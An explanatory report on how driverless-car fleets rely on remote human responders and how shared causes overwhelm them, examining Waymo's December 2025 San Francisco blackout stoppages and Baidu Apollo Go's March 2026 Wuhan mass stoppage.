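# Surges of Help Requests When Many AI Systems Meet the Same Unfamiliar Condition

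## Why do AI systems ask people for help, and who answers?

Driverless taxis and trucks have nobody on board to take the wheel, but the companies that run them keep people on duty to answer the vehicles' requests for help. In this work, called remote assistance, a person at a desk, sometimes in another country, gives a vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle still drives itself. The message that begins the exchange is a help request, and the person who answers it is a responder. A company's responders usually serve its whole fleet, meaning the many vehicles it operates with the same or nearly the same software.

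These vehicles need human responders because they can drive themselves only under certain conditions. Engineers rate driving automation from 0 to 5. A level 4 vehicle does all of the driving as long as conditions stay within set limits, such as a well-mapped part of a city, while a level 5 vehicle would need no such limits. John Krafcik, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, said in 2018 that self-driving cars would never handle all conditions. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020), a mathematical study of how to staff remote support centres, cites that remark as a reason to expect cars to keep needing human help. Engineers can't list every odd situation a car might meet on the road, so designers give the software a way to detect when it is uncertain and a person to contact.

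Much of what the public knows about the practice comes from letters seven companies wrote in early 2026 in reply to questions from Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when an Aurora driverless truck would benefit from a person's judgement. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's global head of operations, told Markey that Waymo's cars also contact a responder in ambiguous situations where the software could confidently proceed, as an extra layer of safety. The number of requests therefore depends on how cautious the designers have made the software as well as on how difficult the road is.

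### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a typical case. A car approaches a construction site where the traffic cones are arranged in an unusual pattern. Its software cannot determine which lane they close, so the car sends a question about it. Waymo's system looks for a free remote assistance agent, a person certified to handle that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras alongside a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the footage to see how the situation arose.

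Some requests only need the agent to check whether anyone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. For the cones, the agent only has to mark a lane as closed. In other cases the agent asks the car to use a particular lane, and in the hardest ones proposes a path for it to follow. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a car faces a truck on a blocked, narrow street, and the agent's guidance helps the car make more room for the truck by using a private driveway, which it would normally avoid.

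An AI system's waiting behaviour is what it does between sending a help request and receiving an answer. The car remains in control while it waits and keeps acting on what its sensors detect. Often the scene changes during those seconds, for example because the lane clears, and the car no longer needs an answer. According to McNamara, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

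When advice arrives, the software checks it against current conditions, then uses or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it, then follows the agent's next suggestion once the road is clear. The average time from request to answer, including transmission and the agent's reading and typing, is "a matter of seconds". The agent then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from any other car.

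The software's check on human advice can fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The quality of human answers therefore affects safety even though the car does the driving, and a hurried answer can cause harm.

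### Advice and remote driving

California law distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, which press accounts often confuse. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, and who may also give it new goals or alert it to the need to stop safely. It defines a remote driver as someone who does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and acceleration.

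A remote driver must stay with one car for as long as the driving lasts, over a connection fast enough to steer by. Daw and colleagues point out that a person who only picks or draws a path can finish in less time than the car takes to drive it. That person can then help another car. The small staffs described below depend on this difference.

Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but a specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move forward at 2 miles per hour until it is out of the traffic lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) also describes this tool. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside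 training.

If no usable answer comes, the car needs to stop somewhere safe. California uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Aurora wrote that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. However, the legal definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop, and a car stopped in a traffic lane may be in a stable state but still hold up a bus or a fire engine.

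After driverless cars blocked traffic, interfered with light rail and impeded emergency crews, the California Public Utilities Commission began requiring separate reports of long stops, which it calls stoppage events. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes these generally as situations in which cars "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". For reporting purposes, a stop counts if it lasts 120 seconds or more and the car cannot proceed without outside help.

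### Waymo's responders and its fleet

Waymo has published more about its staffing than most of its competitors. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Each week the cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent spent on duty.

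Waymo has 70 people at work at a given moment, and it employs or contracts considerably more to cover all the shifts. McNamara gave examples of shifts that run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Filling 70 places around the clock on that pattern would take about 210 people a day, plus more to cover days off.

The agents work in four centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines, with about half of the staff in each country. If one centre fails, the system passes its work to the others. Each agent may handle only the types of request he or she has passed a test for. The most complex tasks go to an Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. The team deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. The figure of 70 includes this team, so fewer than 70 people may be free for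 any one kind of question.

Politicians have focused on the overseas centres. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo was the only one of the companies to use them, and that Markey had asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry. Part of the concern is the delay in signals between car and agent. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. McNamara told Markey that network quality matters more than distance, since the two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office rejected that argument in its later report because the delay for the overseas agents is significantly higher.

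A network delay of a tenth of a second could be serious for a person steering a car remotely, but it makes little difference to a question about cones, because the agent needs seconds to look and reply. Neither figure includes the time a request waits for a free agent. When many cars send requests together, that wait can far exceed the network delay.

Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The count of 70 agents was for the February fleet. It can't be used to estimate the ratio of agents to vehicles in the larger fleet, because Waymo expects to adjust its staffing as its cars need less help per mile.

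### Why one responder can serve dozens of cars

Before remote assistance, the usual safeguard was a safety driver who sat in the driver's seat of each car, ready to take over. This occupied one person per car at all times, however rarely the car needed help. People in a shared centre can each help many cars in a day. Daw and colleagues concluded that self-driving technology was already good enough in 2020 for such centres to be substantially more efficient than safety drivers. They reached this conclusion for a demanding design in which each call for help goes to many responders at once, and each responder judges a different simulated version of what might happen next.

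The saving depends on requests being rare and short. If a car needed 20 seconds of attention in an hour (an invented figure), its responder would be free for the other 59 minutes and 40 seconds. The actual frequency of requests is not public. All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their responders step in. Waymo treats its figures as a trade secret, although it says that requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

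Requests must also be roughly independent of one another. Oddly placed cones in Phoenix don't affect whether a car in Los Angeles meets a double-parked lorry. With thousands of cars, such chance events largely even out, so the total number of requests per minute stays near its average. Some of the variation is also predictable. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and uses projections of trips and mileage to decide how many agents it needs. A company can then staff for the expected load plus a margin that can be small compared with the fleet.

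A similar arrangement exists outside driving. AI agents that write software or do office work carry out long tasks by themselves, but their makers or users often have them pause for a person's approval before actions such as deleting files, messaging a customer or spending money. An agent may also stop because its instructions are unclear. The person who answers is often the user who set the task, and that user may have several agents running at once. An organisation can also route approvals to a shared team. Unlike a stopped car, a paused agent does not block a street, but its work stops until someone answers. One person can look after many agents only while few of them pause at the same time.

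### When requests stop being independent

A correlated surge is a jump in help requests that comes from a shared cause, meaning one event or change that affects many members of a fleet at the same time, rather than from chance. Shared causes fall into three kinds:

- a failure of common infrastructure, such as the power supply to traffic signals or the mobile network that links cars to their responders;
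- a change in common software, such as an update that makes every vehicle less certain about a situation it used to handle;
- an unusual event in the world, such as a flood that puts many vehicles in unfamiliar conditions together.

Running the same software in every car adds to the problem because the cars are likely to respond alike. If a dark traffic signal leads one car to request help, it will probably lead most of the others nearby to do the same, whereas human drivers would react in different ways and few would call for help. Waymo's agents may also have to answer a larger share of the requests. Cars usually resolve most of their own requests within seconds because the scene in front of them changes, but the signal will stay dark until its power returns.

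If every Waymo car had asked for help at the same moment in February, about 42 out of every 43 would have had to wait, even with all 70 agents free and qualified to answer. Most shared causes are more local. A power cut in one city affects only the cars there, and a national pool of agents has an advantage over separate city teams because it can turn to those cars. A local event can still produce a great many requests. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars there sent what the company called a "concentrated spike" of requests, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review.

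## What happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage of December 2025?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire in a substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes or in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Waymo suspended its ride service early that evening and resumed it the next day. The outage is unusually well documented because state regulators questioned Waymo, the city searched its emergency logs, and the electricity company hired engineers to investigate the fire.

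### The day by the clock

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also sends a confirmation check, which asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it should cross, and waits for the answer. Many cars did this on the same afternoon, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

Some traffic signals were dark as early as noon. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers for the next few hours and, according to the company, had no notable trouble at those intersections. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling cars back to their depot because some of its own buildings had lost power, but it kept the ride service open. At 4 pm its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars were still serving the city, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*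 (2026), Mass Transit's reprint of a later Chronicle article.

At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to "markedly exceed" their usual level, and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in.

Nine minutes earlier, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, about a car that was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Lurie also called Mawakana. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor said he had asked Waymo to get its cars off the road immediately and that the company had complied. The time of the call is not public, so it is unclear how much the suspension resulted from the mayor's request rather than Waymo's own assessment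 of the streets. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana wrote to Lurie that all the locations were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

### Why did the surge come so late?

The surge in help requests came five hours after the first traffic signals went dark. Comparing the timeline of the power failure with Waymo's timeline explains much of that delay.

The signals that were dark at noon were probably unrelated to the substation fire, which had not started yet. CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power* put the day's first outage at about 9:40 am, and KQED mentioned reports of morning outages on the city's western side. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the electricity company, later commissioned an investigation from the engineering firm Exponent, whose *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) dates the electrical fault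 that started the fire to 1:04 pm. Protective equipment cleared the fault within 60 milliseconds, and only about 14,000 customers had a sustained outage at that point, but the total later passed 120,000.

Most of the increase came when PG&E turned the power off on purpose. A third of the substation was already out of action, and operators shut down the other two-thirds so that firefighters could enter safely, according to the electricians' union account, IBEW 1245's *How experience and skill guided 1245 members through the SF Mission Substation* (2026). PG&E said the outage peaked at about 4 pm with this shutdown, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*, but CBS News reported that about 30% of the city had no power just before 3 pm. On either timing, the blackout reached its full extent one to two hours before the surge. It was still close to its peak during the surge, when PG&E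 counted 125,558 customers without power at 5:41 pm (Mission Local, 2025).

Waymo has not explained the remaining delay. Several conditions changed during those two hours, and any of them could have made the software less certain at dark signals:

- Traffic thickened. A four-way stop is easy to read when drivers take turns, and much harder when they push in or when a police officer is waving vehicles through, as officers were at some intersections.
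- Night fell. The sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 pm in late December, and a rideshare driver told the Commission of heavy rain that day.
- Waymo's own recall may have sent cars through the blackout. One widely shared video showed Waymos with their lights blinking outside the depot at 14th and Folsom streets.
- Stopped cars held up other cars, which then faced blocked intersections of their own.

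No published evidence favours one of these over the others. It would help to know how many requests came in each hour, how many cars were on the road, and how long agents took to answer, but Waymo has released none of these figures.

Waymo's description of a trouble-free early afternoon also needs some qualification. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and emergency department records, shows that the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Residents began complaining at about the same time. Someone called the city's 311 line at about 2:30 pm to report a Waymo stuck at a dark signal on Geary Boulevard, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell's San Francisco Standard article, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025). These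 isolated cases are compatible with Waymo's statement that requests did not surge until 5 pm, but they show that individual cars were getting stuck more than two hours before that.

### How many cars stopped?

Waymo at first refused to disclose how many of its cars had stopped. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a hearing on 9 January, the judge, Robert Mason, asked whether even that number was confidential. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, replied that it was a trade secret, because a competitor could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals and work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the main figures in its filing. Its blog post of 23 December, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, had already given the number of dark signals its cars crossed.

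| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that operated in the outage area at some time between noon and 11 pm |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that Saturday |
| 1,593 | Stoppage events in the outage area between noon and 11 pm |
| Over 96% | Share of those events that ended with the car driving on by itself |

A stoppage event lasts at least two minutes, and one car can have several in an evening. In this outage, cars in the area averaged almost two each. Several accounts have counted each event as a separate car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) referred to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 had stalled, but Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December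 power outage*, correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages. The number of different cars involved is still unknown.

Not all the stops took place at dark signals. Waymo said the total may include cars held up by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine problems such as a crowded merge. It added that it can't be certain a car needed the help it received without an expert's review of each case. These cautions are reasonable, but Waymo has the records needed for such a review and has not published one.

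The figure of 7,000 crossings supports Waymo's claim that its software can usually handle a dark signal. It doesn't give a success rate, because a car that waited ten minutes for an agent and then crossed may be counted as both a crossing and a stoppage. If every stoppage had happened at a dark signal and ended in a crossing, a little over a fifth of the crossings would have followed a wait of two minutes or more. The real share must be lower, by an unknown amount. The number of confirmation requests is also missing. It could be much larger than the number of stoppages, because a request that an agent answered within two minutes wouldn't appear in these figures.

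### How many cars did people have to move?

Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told KQED that the company knew of 62 manual retrievals by its roadside crews or by tow trucks. SFCTA's figure was "at least 63". The city's transport agency had earlier estimated "as many as 64" by taking the 4% of stoppages not covered by Waymo's 96% figure.

The agency got 64 by rounding up 63.7, which is four per cent of 1,593. But Waymo had said that *over* 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on, which means at most 63 retrievals and is consistent with both 62 and 63. A difference of one or two could also depend on whether a count includes the two cars that Teicher said firefighters or police officers had moved. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic, so the total overstates how many were blocking a street when a crew arrived.

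Waymo and the city disagree more about how many cars emergency workers moved. Waymo knew of two. The city found records of at least four incidents in which its first responders moved a stopped driverless car, and it believes the true number is higher because crews had more urgent work than writing reports.

The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the streets stayed blocked, because a car that set off after two minutes counts the same as one that set off after fifty. The city has asked for the duration and location of each stop, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed reports it submits to the Commission.

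### What the city recorded

San Francisco's agencies identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They counted several calls about the same blockage as one incident and left out general complaints without a location. About a quarter of the incidents involved more than one car. Seven involved Waymo cars that blocked the city's buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

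Public reports are an imperfect basis for comparison, but they seem to have understated the problem far more than they exaggerated it. They cover only 42 incidents, compared with 1,593 stoppages. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who lives in San Francisco, suggested to The San Francisco Standard that drivers go around a single stalled car and call the city only when there are several. Transit controllers also heard of more blockages by radio or word of mouth than they had time to write down. Some factors may have inflated the reports, since people in a blackout may be quicker to complain and videos of stranded Waymos were spreading online by dusk.

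Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not by itself free cars already stuck at intersections, and cars heading to depots could still meet dark signals and send more requests. The lag may also partly reflect how long people waited to complain. Waymo's blog post says the suspension ensured that its cars did not "further add to the congestion or obstruct emergency vehicles" at the height of the recovery, but the city's reports make that hard to accept for the first two hours.

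The fire department's dispatch records contain two cases besides the car at the substation. At 5:14 pm dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The records don't include information about the patient. At 5:32 pm the department sent crews to a fire in Chinatown and sent an electronic notice asking driverless-car companies to avoid the area. The first crew got through in four minutes, but a Waymo on Grant Avenue blocked another. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was on hold at 5:45 and still waiting at 5:53. The blocked crew's vehicle seems to be the fire engine in the mayor's text message.

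At the January hearing, before the city published these records, Stoddard told the Commission that Waymo knew of a small number of stops "of short duration" in front of emergency vehicles, a description that does not fit the 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to driverless cars, so waiting on hold took time they needed for other emergencies.

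The hotline had also failed six months before the outage. During another emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

According to Transport Topics (2025), a rider in a stopped car called Waymo for help, gave up because so many other passengers were calling, and walked the last few blocks home. Within a few hours, the outage had overloaded the agents who handled the cars' requests, the hotline for emergency workers and the support line for passengers. Waymo later told city officials that the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, which suggests that the two channels shared staff or at least depended on each other.

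### Too many requests, a weak network or bad management?

Waymo settled on the explanation that its cars requested confirmation checks faster than agents could answer them. The company says it introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the event it began refining them "to match our current scale", which is close to an admission that the fleet had outgrown the procedure. It also now sends cars information about regional outages so that they need to ask less often.

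In the first two days, many outsiders suspected the mobile network instead, because the blackout had disrupted cellular service and a car without a connection can't receive advice. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this explanation in an email quoted by Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, writing that the software had sought more context "in limited instances" and that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some of the replies. The next day's blog post described a spike and a backlog but did not mention connectivity, and neither does the January 2026 filing. Waymo has not said whether it found that connectivity was a minor cause or not a cause at all.

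The surge in requests is evidence against a general loss of connection. Cars send requests over the same network that carries the answers, so if they had been cut off, agents would have received fewer requests than usual. A weak connection could still have made the backlog worse without causing it. Slow video would have made each request take longer to answer, so agents would have cleared fewer per hour as more came in. Records of dropped and delayed transmissions would show whether this happened, but they are not public.

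Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" in which Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

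The timeline partly supports this criticism. By 3 pm Waymo knew that its own buildings had no power, and by 4 pm about a third of the city was dark, but the company kept the service open for another two hours. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which implies that it had no such automatic alert on 20 December.

In Waymo's defence, it says its cars were coping until about 5 pm, and closing a taxi service leaves people with fewer ways to travel in a blackout that has also disrupted trains and trams. But only an early shutdown could have helped much, because Waymo needed an hour or more after 5:55 pm to clear the locations that the mayor had reported. To have the streets clear when requests surged at 5 pm, it would have had to stop taking passengers at perhaps 3:30 or 4 pm, based only on the size of the blackout, before its own request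 numbers were alarming. Koopman's rule of suspending service at the first sign of trouble would have required this if the stuck car at the substation counted as one. Under that rule, Waymo would also shut down unnecessarily in some outages that turn out to be small.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raised two further possibilities, both of which he labelled as speculation. The first is that agents replied but the cars rejected their advice. Nothing published since supports this. The second is that Waymo had enough agents to do better than it did but managed the queue of requests badly. Smith had noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others. Advice to a blocked car is useless until the car in front has moved, and a system that treats each request separately can't take account of that. At the March hearing, Waymo told the city that it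 had been creating a way to rank operational problems by priority. This gives the second possibility some indirect support, because Waymo would have had less need to create one if it had already had a good one in December.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, reached the opposite conclusion from Koopman. He defended Waymo's performance and argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to cross without the extra human check. The 7,000 successful crossings support his view but do not settle the matter, because Waymo has not said how often agents answered "no" or corrected a car's plan. If agents nearly always agreed with the software, the checks added delay and little safety, but if agents often prevented mistakes, removing the checks would reduce the jams at the risk of causing collisions.

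These explanations mostly concern different points in one chain of events. The software sent confirmation requests faster than the agents could answer them, and the cars stood still while they waited. Managers then kept the service open until the streets were jammed. The volume of requests is the best-supported cause, because Waymo holds the records and admitted it against its own interest. The network's role is unproven. How much managers could have reduced the disruption depends on how many agents were available that evening. Waymo has not disclosed that number, and its published staffing figure dates from two months later.

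People also disagree about whether the outage should have been a surprise. Waymo called it a "novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios, "This is not an edge case," and added that California loses power all the time. Both are partly right. Outages are common and Waymo had handled small ones, but this was the first to darken so much of the city since its fleet there had grown to about 1,000 cars. It is hard to predict from how a procedure works for ten cars at a dark signal how it will work for several hundred.

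### Tesla's comparison

The day after the blackout, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that "Tesla Robotaxis were unaffected by the SF power outage". Tesla (2026) likewise told the Commission that its ride service completed every trip on the day of the blackout without interruption, and that Waymo had "conceded" that requests exceeded its capacity for remote assistance. Waymo itself said, more mildly, that the volume of requests was higher than typical and that replies took longer than usual.

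Tesla's cars in San Francisco had a person in the driver's seat. They use level 2 automation, in which the software steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's representative, Casey Blaine, confirmed at the January hearing that the company was not operating autonomous vehicles in California. Because each car had a driver who could take over without a mobile connection, a blackout could not produce a backlog of help requests.

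The comparison shows that a car with an attentive person in it could get through the streets, as Uber and taxi drivers also found when they steered around stalled Waymos, but not how Tesla's driverless software would have behaved. A fairer comparison would be with another driverless fleet on the same streets. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was running vehicles in San Francisco at the time, but it did not answer The San Francisco Standard's questions about the blackout, and its lawyer told the Commission in January that she had not had enough time to prepare a reply.

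### The city hearing of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo in public. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, apologised and said Waymo took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening", which refers more clearly to the unanswered telephones than to the stopped cars.

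City officials were most concerned about who has to move a stranded vehicle. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, said that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car remotely, but that they can't always reach the company and its staff sometimes can't move the car. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency management department, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed that first responders should not have this role.

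Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who had called the hearing, asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines to judge conditions in San Francisco during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company, answered that the agents' location "had no implications" for what happened. That is plausible with regard to network delay. Jain also said that Waymo analyses demand for assistance in detail and can increase the supply of agents to match, but he did not explain why the supply had not kept up on 20 December.

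Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many agents the company has for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Cooper said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. He also would not commit Waymo to connecting its software to the city's notices about areas to avoid, a step that both the fire department and the emergency management department had recommended. Separately, the city asked state regulators to require emergency plans for driverless fleets.

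## What other shared causes have left whole fleets needing people at once?

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars could still contact their responders but sent more requests than the responders could answer promptly. Other events have stopped many driverless cars at once but required different work from people. In some, the cars seem to have lost the connection they use to request help. In others, traffic or water blocked the cars, and they needed a clear road or a tow truck more than advice. Companies rarely publish counts of help requests, so calls from passengers and the police are often the only public sign of how much help a fleet needed.

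### A lost connection in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Wuhan was its largest market. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The trouble had probably started about ten minutes earlier. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a woman surnamed Zhou, who got in at about 8:30 pm and whose car stopped more than ten minutes later. A man surnamed Lu said at about 10:40 pm that he had been stuck for nearly two hours.

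Wuhan's ring roads are elevated and have no traffic lights, so a stopped car there is in more danger than one at a San Francisco intersection. Lu's car stood in the middle of the Third Ring Road while large trucks passed on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic and phoned the police instead, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Several vehicles rear-ended stalled cars, though nobody was hurt. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, told BBC News that driverless cars could "still go wrong in completely new ways". The Next Web (2026), which quoted him, noted that a human driver who falls ill creates one hazard, while a fleet-wide failure creates dozens or hundreds at once.

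The number of stopped cars is uncertain. A traffic officer said in a video that it was at least 100, and most later reports used that figure. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 100 days after the event, puts the number at 80 to 100. Carscoops, a motoring site, reports as many as 200.

Estimates of the local fleet's size also vary. The Independent's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) puts it in the "hundreds", while Caixin's page gives more than 1,000. If the larger figure is right, about nine in ten of the cars either were parked that evening or kept driving. Knowing which would help identify the cause, because a fault in one group of servers could stop some cars and leave others running, whereas a complete break between the fleet and Baidu's computers should have affected nearly every car in service.

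### Unanswered buttons and calls

Passengers could call for help using an SOS button, the back-seat screen or a phone hotline, but for many of them none of these worked well. Lu filmed the car's system cutting off one call after another. He eventually reached the hotline, where an agent promised to send a specialist. After waiting nearly an hour, he called the police, who arrived at about 11 pm with an Apollo Go driver. Zhou also spent a long time calling before anyone answered, and an hour and a half later no specialist had come. Passing traffic police got her out, and Apollo Go still charged her the full fare. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who had to phone the hotline more than 20 times to get through.

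At least one passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the SOS button, after waiting ten minutes for staff the car's screen had promised within five. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out and left. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats this account from another Chinese outlet, Red Star News. The voice line was therefore working in at least one car. Too many passengers calling too few agents would explain why others failed to get through, but nobody has published the call records.

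The cars stayed stopped even when passengers reached an agent. Police and Apollo Go staff had to go from vehicle to vehicle, helping passengers out and towing the cars. They finished evacuating the passengers in the early hours of 1 April, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). In San Francisco, by contrast, nearly all the stoppages had ended when the cars drove on by themselves. Baidu has not released a comparable figure, but the accounts from Wuhan mostly describe rescues and towing.

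### What stopped the cars?

The police gave the cause only as a "system failure". About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue", according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. The July article from 凤凰网科技 states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that a "minimum risk strategy" then made them stop where they were.

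Carscoops instead says that Baidu's engineers instructed the cars to stop and immediately collect data. The Chinese reports named here don't mention such an order. If Carscoops is right, the cars were still connected and the shared cause was a decision by their operator. Lu told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, which suggests that Baidu could communicate with the car by then, either because the connection had come back or because it had never failed.

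A lost connection is still the best-supported explanation, because the voice message, the agent's answer and Zhu's reasoning all point to it. But the message and the answer both came from Apollo Go, so they are not independent evidence.

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) grouped Wuhan's robotaxi stoppage with San Francisco's, calling it the second mass failure in under four months, and blamed robotaxis' vulnerability on centralised cloud systems. The two failures probably worked in nearly opposite ways. Cars that lose their connection can't send requests, so an alert for a sudden increase in requests, like the one Waymo has since added for dark signals, would not go off. Passengers and other drivers may notice the failure before the company's staff do. When City News Service asked about the stoppage, an Apollo Go customer service representative claimed to know of no widespread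 malfunction.

Cars that lose their connection don't have to stop in traffic. Zhu thought Apollo Go's cars should have pulled over, as Waymo says its own cars would. A draft Chinese safety standard would require a car's own software to handle such cases.

### No published cause, and a partial return

On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the investigation's findings would be made public. More than seven months later, Baidu had not published a cause. In Baidu's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from May, chief executive Robin Li refers to "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but does not mention the outage. FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repairs. Huxiu's *走向全国* (2026), a 27 November review of the company's third-quarter results, also gives no cause and says the results omitted Wuhan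 from their account of robotaxi progress.

In August, Baidu updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they book a ride. The updated notice lists network faults, communication breaks and power failures among the known risks.

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended the service across Wuhan. By early July, most of the cars were standing under covers in remote car parks. By 3 August, passengers could book rides again in three outlying districts. Users in the city's development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without any car accepting their order.

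According to Huxiu, local officials told residents in November that the cars were doing road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial trips. The partial return in August may therefore have been smaller than it first appeared, or Baidu may have cut it back since.

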